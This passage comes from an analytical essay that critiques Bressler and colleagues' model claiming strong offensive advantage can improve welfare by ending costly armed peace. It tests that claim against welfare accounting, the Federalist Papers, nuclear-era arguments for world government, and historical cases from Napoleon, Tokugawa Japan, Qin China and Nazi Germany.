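Proposition 5 compares war with a peace in which both states spend exactly a*. The comparison relies on Fearon's assumption that competition over the disputed issues keeps both states from spending less. That assumption is hardest to satisfy when peace is expensive, as Proposition 5 requires.

In a steady competition with equal arms, each state wins half of the issues, worth γ/2 per period. It could always give up the issues and spend nothing, so it will not spend more than γ/2 to compete. Competition alone cannot sustain a burden above 0.25 in the example, however sharply the division of the issues depends on arms. With μ at 1 and a fixed cost of war, war was better only if a* exceeded 0.25, even when wartime arms cost almost nothing. The example in which war is better therefore violates the model's assumption.

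More generally, if a* cannot exceed γ/2, war can be better than peace only if

γ > c + δ(1 − μ) + 2(1 − δ)a_w

The disputed issues must be worth more than all three losses from war combined. Since γ is at most 1 in the model, this rules out expensive wars and wars that destroy much of the conquered country's value.

War still leaves states better off in some cases. If μ is 1 and the cost of war is only 0.2, states at m = 0.22 need an arms burden of about 0.24, which competition could sustain if the division of the issues depended strongly enough on arms. Peace then gives them a combined 20.3. If m rises above about 0.28, peace fails, and a war with full mobilization gives them a combined 21, a gain of about 3 percent.

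At higher arms burdens, each state may be tempted to cut its spending and accept a worse deal on the issues. Judging by Jackson and Morelli's model, both would then vary their arms unpredictably and sometimes fight. Such a peace could be worse than the one in Proposition 5 because it risks war, or better because the states might spend less on arms. Bressler and colleagues do not calculate its value, so their proof does not show whether a decisive war would improve on it.

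## Whose welfare the model counts

The model counts the combined welfare of two states and does not measure how people in either country live. Bressler and colleagues define a state's welfare as the present value of its payoffs, and they can add the two values because both states want the same things and have the same resources. When war yields more total welfare than peace, the loser still gets zero forever after the war, but the winner's gain more than offsets that loss.

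Bressler and colleagues nonetheless write that the union of England, Scotland and Wales was good for the people of Great Britain, and that Qin Shi Huang's conquest of the other Chinese kingdoms was good for the Chinese people. Those claims may be true, but they depend on how the new rulers governed, which the model leaves out.

### Two countries and a quick war

Suppose two equal countries, North and South, have ten million people each. To favor the argument, this case uses the earlier example, in which μ is 1 and a war always costs 0.5, and sets aside the doubt about whether states would keep such an expensive peace. With m at 0.36, each country spends 0.445 of its resources on arms, and their total welfare is 16.1. Then a new weapon gives attackers an overwhelming advantage. Both countries attack, and North wins within weeks and rules South from then on. Total welfare rises to almost 20.

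Before the war, each state could expect about 10 from fighting, compared with 8 from continued peace. Afterward, North has 19 and South has only the 1 it consumed before it lost. In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe judges such cases by what each side could expect beforehand, and calls peace too costly when both sides could expect to do better by fighting. On this view, both countries had reason to fight, as they might have reason to enter a lottery, and the loser's regret does not show that fighting was a mistake.

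But governments enter this lottery for people who may not have agreed to it, and children born later in the South must live with the result. The bet also appeals only to those who don't mind risk. At peace, each country has about 0.8 per period to live on. After the war, the two have 2.0 between them, so if the winner takes everything, each side faces an even chance of 2.0 or nothing. Someone whose satisfaction equals the square root of income, like the rulers in Fearon's example, would value that gamble the same as a guaranteed 0.5, and so would prefer peace. The same person would choose war only if the loser were guaranteed slightly more than a tenth of the combined income.

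If the North won and gave the South half of everything, both populations would be better off than under the armed peace. But nobody can make the North share once the South has no army, and if the North keeps the whole gain, the South's population doesn't benefit from it.

### What the conquered keep

μ is the value of a conquered country to its conqueror, not to its inhabitants, so very different kinds of rule can have the same μ.

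| What happens to the conquered country | μ | Share of its value the model counts as lost | Share of its income the inhabitants keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conqueror takes half of its output and leaves the rest | 0.5 | Half | Half |
| Resistance and garrisons use up half, and the conqueror takes the rest | 0.5 | Half | None |
| The conqueror takes everything | 1 | None | None |
| The conqueror values the inhabitants like its own people and lets them keep their income | 1 | None | All |

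A lenient conqueror can therefore look wasteful in the model, while a ruthless one looks efficient.

Counting the inhabitants can reverse the result. In the worked example, where μ is 0.5, war always left the two states worse off than the peace it replaced. If the half that the conqueror does not get stays with the conquered people, counting it adds 4.5 to welfare after a war. Under extreme offensive advantage, total welfare after a war is then 20.0 instead of 15.5, slightly more than the 19.7 under the most expensive peace the states could keep. The states behave as before, because conquest is worth no more to them.

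The model can understate or overstate the harm conquest does to people. If a conqueror enslaves a population and profits from its labor as much as the old state did, μ is 1 and the model records no loss. But people whose own rulers treated them brutally may gain from conquest, although the model assigns zero to their defeated state.

### Deaths and self-rule

The model counts only the winner's losses from war. Deaths on the losing side do not enter the total unless they make the conquered country less valuable to its new rulers. For example, destroying Baghdad made the Mongol threats described earlier more believable. Wherever that led enemies to surrender, the model would show a higher m and smaller losses from war. Estimates of the number of people killed in Baghdad range from hundreds of thousands to millions, but their deaths would barely change the model's total.

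If each period is a year, North and South's gain of 3.9 from war equals 39 million average annual incomes. If we count each death as a loss of 100 years' income, a figure chosen only for illustration, 390,000 deaths, or about 2 percent of the two populations, would cancel that gain. These deaths would be in addition to any already included in the cost of war.

This weakens the case for replacing peace with war. But if two countries are going to fight anyway, counting deaths may strengthen the case for a stronger offense, because a war of one operation probably kills fewer people than a war of five.

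The value of self-rule is harder to estimate. Suppose North lets Southerners keep all their income but gives them no say in government. The war still makes people worse off overall if Southerners would have given up more than 43 percent of their country's income to keep governing themselves. That is a large share, but Ukraine spent 40 percent of its output on its military in 2025 while resisting conquest. Foreign aid helped pay for this, and fear of how an occupier would behave was surely part of the motive.

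People can also lose freedom during an armed peace. Bressler and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out personal liberties, which states in constant fear of war may give up for security. This omission makes such a peace look better than it is. The threat to liberty was central to the argument for uniting the American states.

### The case for union in the Federalist Papers

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote the Federalist Papers in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Jay warned that if America split into three or four nations, they would envy and distrust one another, as most neighboring nations do. Hamilton worked out the consequences of such a split in *The Federalist 8* (1787).

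At first the separate states would have few fortresses and no standing armies. Large states would overrun small ones, but conquests would be "as easy to be made, as difficult to be retained", and wars would consist mostly of plunder. The weaker states would then build fortifications and professional armies, the stronger ones would copy them, and all would give more power to their executives. People living in constant danger would come to see soldiers as their protectors, then as their superiors and finally as their masters.

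Hamilton thought Britain had escaped this because an island with a powerful navy needs only a small army. If Britain had been on the continent, it would probably have fallen under the absolute power of one man. A united America could have the same advantage as an island, since Europe was far away and its colonies near America were weak.

Bressler and colleagues note that these essays make arguments similar to their own. Both favor political union where attack is easy from within but hard from outside, such as on a single island. But Hamilton's account of the early wars counts against the claim that strong offense is better than an even balance. Easy conquest does not end anarchy in that account, because no victor can hold what it takes. He also credited Europe's fortresses and standing armies with sparing it the rapid devastation of earlier wars, though they led to "battles that decide nothing".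 The model cannot represent such a world, since every war in it ends with one state in secure and permanent control.

Besides avoiding a war, a union by consent can preserve much of the self-rule that conquest takes away. The University of Louisville's *On Union, Disunion, and the Extended Republic* explains that divided sovereignty allowed the American states to survive inside the larger nation. Federalist 10 argued that a large republic would contain so many factions that none could easily grow strong enough to oppress the rest.

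### Why states seldom unite by consent

If North and South agreed to disarm and share the disputed issues, each would get 12.5 instead of the 8 it gets from armed peace. But if North secretly kept a small army, it could conquer South and get about 19, leaving South with 1. The two could create a joint army instead, but then whoever controlled it could do the same. Theorists call this inability to make binding promises a commitment problem.

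Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* describes how such a problem defeated plans for international control of atomic weapons in 1946. A report for the US State Department proposed that the United States gradually hand its atomic materials, facilities and know-how to a United Nations commission, which would inspect every country. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans still held the only bombs. The Americans feared giving up their bombs and then discovering that the Soviets had secretly built one.

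President Truman's government shelved the proposal and offered the Baruch Plan instead. Under this plan, the United States would give up nothing until inspection was fully in place, and no country could veto action against a suspected violator. The Soviet Union, which American officials knew had an atomic project, would not accept this. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99 percent guarantee against cheating was not enough.

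Nationalism, the other main obstacle that Bressler and colleagues mention, affects their argument differently. They say that where federation is impossible, conquest may be better than a continued armed peace. This is plausible if two peoples want to unite and only distrust keeps them apart, since conquest then gives them something like the union they wanted, though the war does them great harm. But if they refuse to unite because each wants its own government, their refusal is evidence that they value self-rule more than the money they would save on arms, and conquest would take that self-rule away.

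How one judges the American Civil War depends on whose wishes count. Bressler and colleagues suggest that preserving the Union was enough to make the war worth fighting, even setting aside the immorality of slavery. White Southerners who supported secession could have answered that they preferred a government of their own. But the nearly four million people enslaved in the United States in 1860 had no voice in that choice, and the Union's victory brought them freedom. If people count rather than states, ending slavery is a much stronger reason for the war than avoiding the harms of anarchy. The October 2024 abstract no longer lists the Civil War among its examples.

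### Weapons that make borders indefensible

Some writers have argued that modern weapons make political union necessary for survival. John Herz, who described the security dilemma in 1950, came to believe that nuclear weapons had undermined the territorial state. *John H. Herz* (Stirk 2005) traces the argument to the philosopher Leibniz, who held that a state is sovereign only if it can defend its territory. Herz called this protection the state's "hard shell". He argued that economic blockade, ideological penetration and air warfare had begun to crack it, and that nuclear weapons bypassed it.

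This worry predates nuclear weapons. Herz (1957), in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, quotes Benjamin Franklin, who watched a balloon ascend over Paris in 1783. Franklin asked what prince could afford enough troops to defend a country against ten thousand men descending from the clouds, and thought the prospect might persuade rulers that war was folly.

Jervis, who counted secure nuclear forces as a defensive advantage, asked whether one state could profitably attack another, while Herz asked whether a state could still protect its people. Herz's question is closer to the welfare of people, because an enemy may be able to kill the whole population of a country that nobody can conquer.

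*Beyond Deterrence* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2013) explains that Herz first wanted the superpowers to limit their aims and learn to coexist. People could then develop a sense of humanity as a single group, and institutions might grow from it. Herz did not propose a ready-made world government, whereas the philosopher Bertrand Russell was less patient and called for an international government with a monopoly of force. Herz later had second thoughts about the decline of the nation-state, and *The Territorial State Revisited* (Herz, 1968) retracts some of his earlier ideas.

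Deudney (2024) sets out the modern form of the argument in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*. Missiles can reach any country in under an hour, and smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. A large nuclear attack could therefore destroy the attacker even if nobody retaliated. People who hold this view conclude that humanity must eliminate nuclear weapons as completely as possible and fundamentally change the system of separate states.

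The U-shape model leads to almost the opposite conclusion. If war is that destructive, the Pyrrhic victory condition holds, and the two states need neither arms nor a union. The two views differ mainly over mistakes. States in the model never launch a weapon by accident or misread a warning, whereas Deudney points to nuclear weapons accidents and to the luck that helped the world survive the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. Terrorists or other groups might also obtain a weapon. Bressler and colleagues concede that their model omits accidental nuclear war and the harm a nuclear war would do to other countries.

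Many strategists reject the call for union. Deudney describes one school that sees nuclear weapons as another military innovation and wants states to respond with better weapons and strategy. Its members often regard arms control as a dangerous step toward oppressive world government. Another school would keep separate states and rely on deterrence, using arms control to make it safer.

### The danger of a single government

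Bressler and colleagues say their analysis does not imply that conquering the whole world would improve welfare, because oceans and mountains still favor defenders. They also concede that a bad regime may be harder to remove once it controls more territory and power. Competition between states may also have benefits, and some historians believe rivalry among the city-states of ancient Greece and Renaissance Italy contributed to their cultural achievements.

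Even a small risk of permanent tyranny could outweigh the savings from ending anarchy. Suppose North's government treats everyone fairly after its victory, but each year has some chance of becoming a tyranny that reduces welfare to zero forever. With δ at 0.9, an annual risk of 2.7 percent would cancel the gain from the war. With δ at 0.99 and the same yearly gain, a risk of about 0.24 percent would be enough. Separate states can also become tyrannies, so only the risk added by unification counts against it.

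Separate states also let people leave one government for another, which would be impossible under a world government. Herz observed in 1951, however, that governments had become so powerful and far-reaching that persecuted people could no longer count on escaping abroad.

Deudney shares this fear and, by Craig's account, wants a world union without a powerful central ruler. Its members would divide power among many institutions that restrain one another. Because a world government would have no foreign enemies, it would not need the kind of army that makes national governments dangerous to their own citizens.

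Craig doubts that such a union could stop a nuclear-armed state that defied it. He also expects illiberal nuclear powers to reject it as American domination under another name. He concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on weapons of war could solve the problem for good, but that states will not accept one that a single country effectively controls.

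## What wars and unifications in history show

For a stronger offense to leave states better off, wars must be shorter and cause smaller losses when attackers have the advantage. Conquest must also end the losses from anarchy for long enough to make up for those of the war. Bressler and colleagues support both claims with historical cases, mainly from Napoleonic Europe, Japan and China. Other researchers have tested the first claim on large samples of wars, while support for the second depends mostly on how one interprets individual cases.

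### Are wars shorter when offense is strong?

The European wars that Fearon used to question whether offense causes war seem to support the claim that offensive advantage makes wars shorter. The median war involving a great power lasted four years in 1648–1789 and less than ten months in 1815–1913, when offense was stronger. The later wars caused over six times as many battle deaths per country for each year of fighting. But they ended so much sooner that the great powers lost about 7,000 soldiers a year in battle, compared with about 34,000 a year in the earlier period.

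The comparison of lengths is partly circular, because Fearon inferred the balance from the wars themselves. The death figures are more informative, although they leave out civilians and the soldiers of smaller countries.

A better test measures the conditions at the start of each war and asks whether they predict its length. Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, did this for 77 wars with a hazard model, which estimates how likely a war is to end at any moment, given that it has lasted until then. In the form they used, that rate is

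h(t) = λp(λt)^(p − 1)

where t is the time since the war began and λ depends on conditions such as terrain and the balance of forces. If p is above 1, wars become more likely to end as they go on. If p is below 1, they become less likely to end, and if p is exactly 1, the rate never changes.

Bennett and Stam found that strategy, terrain and military capabilities helped explain how long wars lasted. They expected fast-moving campaigns on open ground to end soonest, guerrilla wars to drag on, and a large advantage in forces, such as four to one, to shorten a war. Surprise attacks and mobilization made little difference on average. After accounting for such conditions, they found no sign that wars became more or less likely to end as they went on. This fits the U-shape model, in which every operation in a war has the same chance of being the last.

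Bennett and Stam made errors when they first reported how accurately their model predicts the length of wars. *Revisiting predictions of war duration* corrects these errors and finds that the model still does better than a naive guess.

Their results only partly support the model. Bressler and colleagues count doctrine and terrain as part of the offense-defense balance, so it supports the model if both affect how long wars last. But the balance in their model also measures the benefit of striking first, and surprise attacks did not shorten wars. An advantage in forces is not part of the balance, so a war that is short because one side is much stronger is not evidence of offensive advantage.

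States also choose their strategies. A government may plan a fast campaign because it expects a weak opponent to collapse. The opponent's weakness would then explain both the plan and the short war.

Nilsson's finding that wars are no shorter when offense has the advantage counts against the model more directly. His dissertation, *War and Unreason*, reports that this held for several measures of the balance. In an interview for Miller-McCune's *Better Weapons Don't Make for Shorter Wars*, he said that having more troops than the enemy is what shortens a war, and that tanks and attack aircraft can seldom overrun an opponent by themselves.

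Most wars therefore end in negotiation, and Nilsson argues that they last as long as one side refuses to lower its demands after doing badly in battle. He studied Finland's two wars against the Soviet Union, the 1965 war between India and Pakistan, and the Iran–Iraq War. Iran's leaders kept fighting Iraq for years despite repeated failures because they expected religious fervor to make up for poor planning. The U-shape model leaves out such beliefs, since its wars end only when one state eliminates the other.

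Bennett and Stam's findings are compatible with Nilsson's because they concern terrain and strategy, which vary from war to war, while Nilsson tested an offense-defense balance shared by the whole system of states. Weapons available to every state may do little to shorten wars, even if a good strategy on suitable terrain shortens them considerably.

Nilsson's result could also mean that the effect is too small to detect. In the model, a war takes three operations on average when m is 0.5 and two when m is 1. If operations also varied randomly in length, a standard statistical test would miss this difference more than half the time, even with 40 wars of each kind and a perfect measure of m. Real measures of the balance are much cruder, so the lack of a clear effect is weak evidence that none exists. Still, without a clear effect, shorter wars can't be treated as an established benefit of offensive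 advantage. Without that benefit, welfare in the worked example recovers only under extreme offensive advantage.

Wars between long-standing enemies may be especially hard to end. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Long added to Bennett and Stam's data a measure of rivalry that gives more weight to recent or severe past conflicts. Rivals fought longer wars, and the measure improved predictions of war length by more than chance would explain (p = 0.023). Long suggests that the people who can remove a leader from power demand more from a settlement with an old enemy, which leaves fewer deals the leader can accept. States that have spent heavily for years to deter each other are likely to be rivals, so the wars that Bressler and colleagues hope will replace a costly peace may be longer than average.

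The model also assumes that stalemates do not change either side's odds. Slantchev (2004), in *How Initiators End Their Wars*, studied 104 wars between 1816 and 1991 and found that initiators tended to do worse the longer the war lasted. This may be because long wars wear attackers down, or because wars drag on when the attacker is weaker than it thought.

Even if a stronger offense shortens the typical war, it might not reduce total harm. Weisiger notes in *Logics of War* that most wars end quickly and do fairly little harm, while a few long and intense ones cause a disproportionate share of deaths. In Fearon's earlier period, the average war killed more than six times as many soldiers as the median war. A change that shortened ordinary wars by a few months but slightly raised the chance of another First World War could easily do more harm than good.

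### Napoleon in central Europe and Russia

Bressler and colleagues compare three of Napoleon's campaigns to show that states fight smaller wars when attackers have the advantage. In 1805 and 1806 he struck immediately with the troops he had. Central Europe had good roads and farmland that fed his soldiers, and the enemy capitals were close.

Napoleon prepared differently for Russia in 1812. He warned his stepson Eugène that without transport "everything is useless" there, and he spent half a year gathering supplies and the largest army Europe had yet seen. He hoped for a quick battle near the border but was ready to winter in Vilnius and continue the war in 1813. He relied on numbers where speed was less useful, as the model predicts.

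| | 1805, against Austria and Russia | 1806, against Prussia | 1812, against Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon's army | 210,000 | 160,000 | 685,000 |
| Time to occupy a major city | Just over two months (Vienna) | 19 days (Berlin) | 12 weeks (Moscow) |
| Napoleon's losses | About 10,000 in the main battles | About 12,000 in the twin battles of Jena and Auerstedt | Most of the army died, deserted or fell into enemy hands |
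| Length of the fighting | About three months | Nine months, including the war against Russia in East Prussia | Just under six months, followed by war in Germany and France until 1814 |

The table supports the claim about the size and cost of wars better than the claim about their length. The Prussian king kept fighting beside his Russian allies after Berlin fell, and the French lost more men at the winter battle of Eylau than at Jena and Auerstedt combined. The war that began in Prussia lasted longer than the Russian campaign if it is counted to its end in July 1807.

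The 1805 and 1812 campaigns also differed in more than geography. By 1812 Napoleon controlled much more of Europe, and roughly half of his invasion force came from outside France. He could not have gathered such an army in 1805. His speed in 1805 also depended on heavy spending before the war, since he had assembled and trained that army for two years on the Channel coast to invade Britain.

The 1809 war in Austria is a useful check on the effect of terrain, because Napoleon fought over much of the same ground as in 1805. By then the Austrians had reformed their army. About 300,000 men fought at Wagram, and the two sides together lost over 70,000 killed, wounded, captured or missing in two days. Napoleon still won within a few months, but the terrain that had kept his losses low in 1805 did not do so again.

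None of these victories ended anarchy. Napoleon took land and money from Austria and Prussia, but both states survived, and in 1813 both joined the coalition that defeated him. His wars look more like a series of decisive operations in a conflict that lasted over a decade than like the model's final victory.

### How Japan became one state

Japan is a clearer case of war ending in unity. From 1467 it broke up into hundreds of small states under warlords called daimyo. Bressler and colleagues describe the first armies as temporary alliances of small bands, rarely with more than a few dozen warriors each, who fought for promised rewards and then went home. Such armies could not hold much territory, and a network of castles protected what each warlord had.

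In the late sixteenth century, Oda Nobunaga, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu built large permanent armies. Hideyoshi used siege cannon and blockades to take castles quickly, usually with few casualties, and controlled all of Japan by 1590. Ieyasu won the battle of Sekigahara in 1600, and his family ruled through the long peace of the Edo period.

Cannon probably mattered less than this account suggests, because Hideyoshi's best-known sieges relied on engineering and patience. He starved out Tottori in 1581, diverted a river to flood the land around Takamatsu in 1582, and surrounded Odawara in 1590 with some 200,000 men until it surrendered after about three months. Each siege required an army that could stay in the field and a government that could feed it. Bressler and colleagues include organization in the offense-defense balance, but this kind of organization also made Hideyoshi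 stronger than his rivals. His success is better evidence of what a more powerful state could do than of attacking having become easier for everyone.

Hideyoshi also avoided many battles by bargaining. Many daimyo submitted because he promised them riches from future conquests, and most of those who cooperated kept their lands. Under the Tokugawa, more than 200 domains still had their own retainers and collected their own taxes. Japan's unification was therefore partly a federation formed under threat of force, which helps explain why it was less destructive than conquering every domain would have been.

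The Tokugawa besieged and destroyed Hideyoshi's heir at Osaka in 1614–15 and put down a large rebellion in 1637–38. Japan then had more than two centuries with almost no war, but throughout it supported a hereditary warrior class of about 6 percent of the population. The daimyo had to spend alternate years in the capital and leave their families there as hostages, at great expense. The Tokugawa paid for security for as long as they ruled, whereas a victor in the model needs no arms after winning.

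### Hideyoshi's invasion of Korea

Japan's unification also harmed its neighbors. In 1592, two years after completing his conquest of Japan, Hideyoshi invaded Korea as the first step toward conquering China. His troops took Seoul in about three weeks. Then the Korean navy cut their supplies, Korean irregulars attacked them on land, and a Chinese army came to Korea's aid. The Imjin War lasted until Hideyoshi died in 1598, with a long truce in the middle. It killed at least hundreds of thousands of people and possibly millions, and Japan gained no territory.

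Bressler and colleagues present Hideyoshi's invasion of Korea as a result of costly peace. He had perhaps the most powerful army in the world, with at least 250,000 experienced soldiers, and no enemies left in Japan. He could keep paying for it, disband it or use it abroad. In the model, peace is costly because states pay for armies to deter rivals. Hideyoshi's army was instead left over from unification, and disbanding it would have meant breaking his promises to the warlords who had joined him.

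Hideyoshi's invasion of Korea is better evidence against the idea that conquest ends the harms of anarchy. In a world of two states, the winner has nobody left to fight, but a unified Japan still had neighbors. Hideyoshi's victory combined many small armies that had threatened one another into one that could threaten the mainland. An estimate of the welfare effects of Japan's unification should include the Koreans and Chinese who died in the war that followed.

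### How Qin conquered China and lost it

At the start of China's Warring States period (475 to 221 BC), fortifications were nearly impregnable, according to Bressler and colleagues. Later, armies had battering rams, catapults and rolling towers that could overcome the strongest walls, and the states replaced feudal levies with large permanent forces. The kingdom of Qin then conquered its six rivals one by one between 230 and 221 BC. (Bressler and colleagues count seven rivals, but Qin was itself one of the seven major kingdoms.) Its king took the title of First Emperor, Qin Shi Huang. He declared in one of his inscriptions that the people were now at peace and would never again need to take up arms.

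The nine years came at the end of a struggle in which Qin had been seizing its neighbors' land for more than a century. The historian Sima Qian, writing about 100 BC, reports that Qin's army killed some 400,000 soldiers of Zhao after the battle of Changping in 260 BC. Such ancient figures are unreliable and probably too high, but few historians doubt that the losses were enormous. By 230 BC Qin was much stronger than any of its remaining opponents.

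Qin's last wars were also large. By Sima Qian's account, Qin first invaded the large southern kingdom of Chu with 200,000 men and failed, then returned with 600,000 and won. Qin seems to have won a fairly quick war by mobilizing as much as it could, whereas the model predicts that states will commit fewer resources to war when offense is very strong.

Hui's *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* compares China from 656 to 221 BC with early modern Europe, because both were systems of sovereign territorial states. In both, conquerors faced rising costs as they expanded, and other states allied to stop them. Hui argues that Qin overcame these obstacles with reforms that strengthened the state and a strategy of divide and conquer. From the middle of the fourth century BC, it registered households, conscripted peasants and rewarded soldiers for success in battle. It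 also bribed officials in other kingdoms and broke up alliances against it. Siege engines cannot easily explain why Qin won, since its rivals had them too. European rulers more often hired mercenaries and borrowed money, which gave them armies without building up the state in the same way.

Other accounts also emphasize administration. Broadstreet's *Why War Didn’t Make the Chinese State* calls Qin the world's pioneer in state administration because of its centralized bureaucracy. Hui, reviewing Dingxin Zhao's *The Confucian-Legalist State*, describes how constant warfare and Legalist reforms, which relied on strict laws and a strong ruler, transformed the old feudal order. If these accounts are right, better siege weapons may have made conquest possible, but Qin's administrative advantage determined which state conquered the others, and perhaps whether any state did.

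The dynasty had fallen by 206 BC, 15 years after its final victory. The emperor had sent an army to the northern frontier, 300,000 strong according to Sima Qian, and conscripted huge numbers of laborers to build walls, roads and palaces. He died in 210 BC, and revolts broke out the next year. Rebel armies restored several of the old kingdoms and then fought one another until Liu Bang, the founder of the Han dynasty, won in 202 BC. Sima Qian reports that one rebel leader had 200,000 surrendered Qin soldiers killed in a single massacre.

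The earlier example in which μ is 1 gives a rough idea of how long unity must last for a conquest to be worthwhile. Armed peace was worth 16.1 to the two states together, and war under extreme offensive advantage was worth almost 20. Suppose the new state eventually breaks up in a war that lowers welfare as much as the first, and its parts return to the old armed peace. If each period is a year, unity must last about 12 years, or about 20 if both wars require full mobilization. Qin's subjects had 12 years between the final victory and the first major revolt.

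Bressler and colleagues can reply that the prosperous Han dynasty soon followed and ruled for most of the next four centuries. Qin's roads, laws and system of administration probably made the Han reunification easier. But Liu Bang had to conquer the country again, and seven kingdoms within the Han empire rebelled in 154 BC. The harm done in achieving Han unity therefore includes the wars to build, destroy and replace the Qin empire.

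### Strong offense without unification

Japan and China both ended in unity, so it is hard to tell from these cases how often a stronger offense leads to unification. Finding out would require a list of all the regions where attackers gained an advantage, including those that remained divided.

Europe belongs on that list. Bressler and colleagues themselves note that siege cannon made medieval walls highly vulnerable in the fifteenth century. The cannon helped some kings consolidate their realms, but nobody unified the continent. Italian architects designed low, thick fortifications with angled bastions, other countries copied them, and defenders regained much of their lost advantage. Napoleon came closer to dominating Europe three centuries later, but his empire lasted about a decade.

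A stronger offense may create only a brief opportunity for conquest. If no state is powerful enough to use it before the defenders adapt, the region pays for new weapons and then new fortresses but remains divided. The U-shape model leaves out this possibility because it holds m fixed.

The chosen cases also make it difficult to separate cause from effect. Historians know that castles had become easier to take in late sixteenth-century Japan partly because Hideyoshi took so many of them. If he had failed, historians might now consider the same cannon unimportant. The two unifications show that conquest can sometimes replace a long period of war with a long peace, but not how likely that outcome is. A government would need to know that likelihood to decide whether to welcome an offensive weapon.

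### German rearmament in the 1930s

Bressler and colleagues' main modern example of a peace too expensive to keep is Nazi Germany. They rely on the historian Adam Tooze, who describes how rearmament took resources from consumers almost from the start. Many German cities were rationing butter and meat by 1935. The armed forces also needed oil, steel and rubber, which Germany struggled to import because it was short of foreign currency.

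General Friedrich Fromm, who ran the army's central administrative office, warned that weapons orders would collapse once rearmament was complete. Converting the arms factories back to civilian production would hurt the economy and leave the army less ready for war. Tooze concludes that war had become the logical consequence of these preparations, even if Hitler had changed his mind.

As in the model, Germany's heavy arms spending made continued peace less attractive. But Hitler was arming to conquer land in eastern Europe, not to deter Germany's neighbors. Germany spent 20 percent of its national product on arms in 1938, while Britain and France spent less than half that share. In the model, this spending would be much closer to the build-up before an attack than to the arms level that two wary states both maintain for deterrence.

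Fromm's problem also differs from the model's because he feared the cost of stopping arms purchases. In the model, arms last for one period and a state can stop buying them at no cost. A government with Fromm's fear might fight even if its rivals offered to disarm, which would be irrational for the states in the model.

The war that followed lasted almost six years in Europe, killed tens of millions of people and ended with Germany occupied and divided. The victors soon began another expensive arms race. The case shows that a government can make peace hard to sustain by arming too heavily, but it does not support the claim that war improves on such a peace.

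### What conquerors gain

Germany's conquests offer evidence about μ, the value of a conquered country to its conqueror. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman examined twentieth-century occupations of industrial societies, including German rule in western Europe, Japan's empire in East Asia and Soviet control of eastern Europe. He found that ruthless conquerors could extract a great deal, because rich societies produce a large surplus and repression usually kept resistance down. Many writers had assumed that modern populations would resist too strongly for occupation to be profitable.

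France is the best-measured case. The economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White estimated in 2008 that its payments to Germany took more than a third of French output in 1941 and 1942, and over half in 1943. They calculated that the burden equaled a 16 percent cut in French consumption for 20 years.

These transfers are huge but still too small for the U-shape argument. In the worked example, μ had to be above 0.71 for war to improve on the most expensive peace, even if states barely armed for the war. Even in 1943, the payments from France correspond to a μ of little more than 0.5, and Germany could not have sustained that rate for long without ruining the French economy. A conqueror that expected to stay might take less each year and gain more in the end by letting the country prosper. Conquerors may also value land for reasons other than revenue. The French figures therefore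 suggest that the argument requires values of μ that are high for a foreign occupation, though they do not establish an upper limit.

Conquest may also have become less profitable since the 1940s. Stephen Brooks argued in 1999 that the most advanced economies are less profitable to conquer now that firms spread production across many countries and depend more on skilled workers. A conqueror has more trouble seizing a supply chain or making engineers inventive than seizing a steel mill or a coal mine.

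Qin and the Tokugawa faced fewer of these difficulties. They conquered agricultural societies that shared much of their culture, and their main prize was land, which could not be moved away and kept producing after the conquest. Their μ was probably higher than that of any modern occupier, so their success is a poor guide to what a conqueror could gain today.

### Unified empires and divided regions

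If anarchy is as harmful as the model implies, regions should grow richer after unification. Bressler and colleagues say that China was most prosperous when a single dynasty ruled it and that unity brought prosperity to Japan. Economic historians' findings are more mixed.

In *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730–1874* (2019), Jean-Pascal Bassino, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimated Japanese output per person over more than eleven centuries. It grew mainly in two periods, 1450–1600 and after 1721. The first coincides almost exactly with Japan's civil wars, which lasted more than a century. In the first 120 years of Tokugawa peace, output per person hardly changed, but the population grew rapidly, so peace allowed Japan to support many more people at about the same standard of living. That is a real gain, though the figures do not support a simple account in which civil war held down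 output per person until conquest raised it.

The same pattern may hold more widely. *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe*, from The Scholar's Stage, describes how trade intensified and living standards rose while armies grew and the number of states shrank. Rulers who needed money for war had reason to encourage trade and clear new farmland. In the model, by contrast, arms spending is pure waste and rivalry can never raise a state's resources.

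China's Song dynasty (960–1279) is another awkward case. Historians often regard it as a high point of the premodern Chinese economy, yet it never ruled all of China and always had powerful neighbors. At times its army had more than a million men. After a treaty in 1005, it paid the northern Liao empire 100,000 ounces of silver and 200,000 bolts of silk a year, and the two states stayed at peace for over a century. States in the model cannot buy peace this way. The Song eventually fell to the Mongols despite its wealth.

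Walter Scheidel goes further in *Escape from Rome* (2019), arguing that Europe's failure to rebuild a single empire after Rome fell made modern economic growth possible. No ruler could suppress new ideas across all of Europe, and merchants and thinkers could leave a ruler who treated them badly. If Scheidel is right, the long-run benefits of division could be far greater than any savings on arms from unification. The argument is hard to test, because industrialization began only once and Europe differed from China in many other ways.

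*Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), by the economists Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng, comes closest to weighing the costs against the benefits. China faced one severe threat, from the steppe to its north, which encouraged it to centralize. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions and stayed divided. Ko, Koyama and Sng find that centralization let China tax its people less, so its population grew faster than Europe's in peacetime. Bressler and colleagues expect the same saving from ending anarchy. But a unified China was more fragile when an invasion came, because an enemy that broke through its defenses could bring down the government of the whole country. China's population therefore fell steeply in bad times, while Europe's was steadier.

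## More than two states, hidden intentions and misjudged odds

The U-shape model has two equal states that know each other's strength and aims, judge the odds of war correctly and face a fixed offense-defense balance. Real governments rarely meet any of these conditions. Relaxing most of these assumptions makes war a worse substitute for armed peace, although hidden information may be most harmful in the middle of the U.

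### When the winner still has a rival

Bressler and colleagues acknowledge that a two-state model leaves out balancing and bandwagoning. States balance when they join others against the strongest state, and bandwagon when they join the strongest. A third state also makes victory less valuable, because the winner still has another state to deter.

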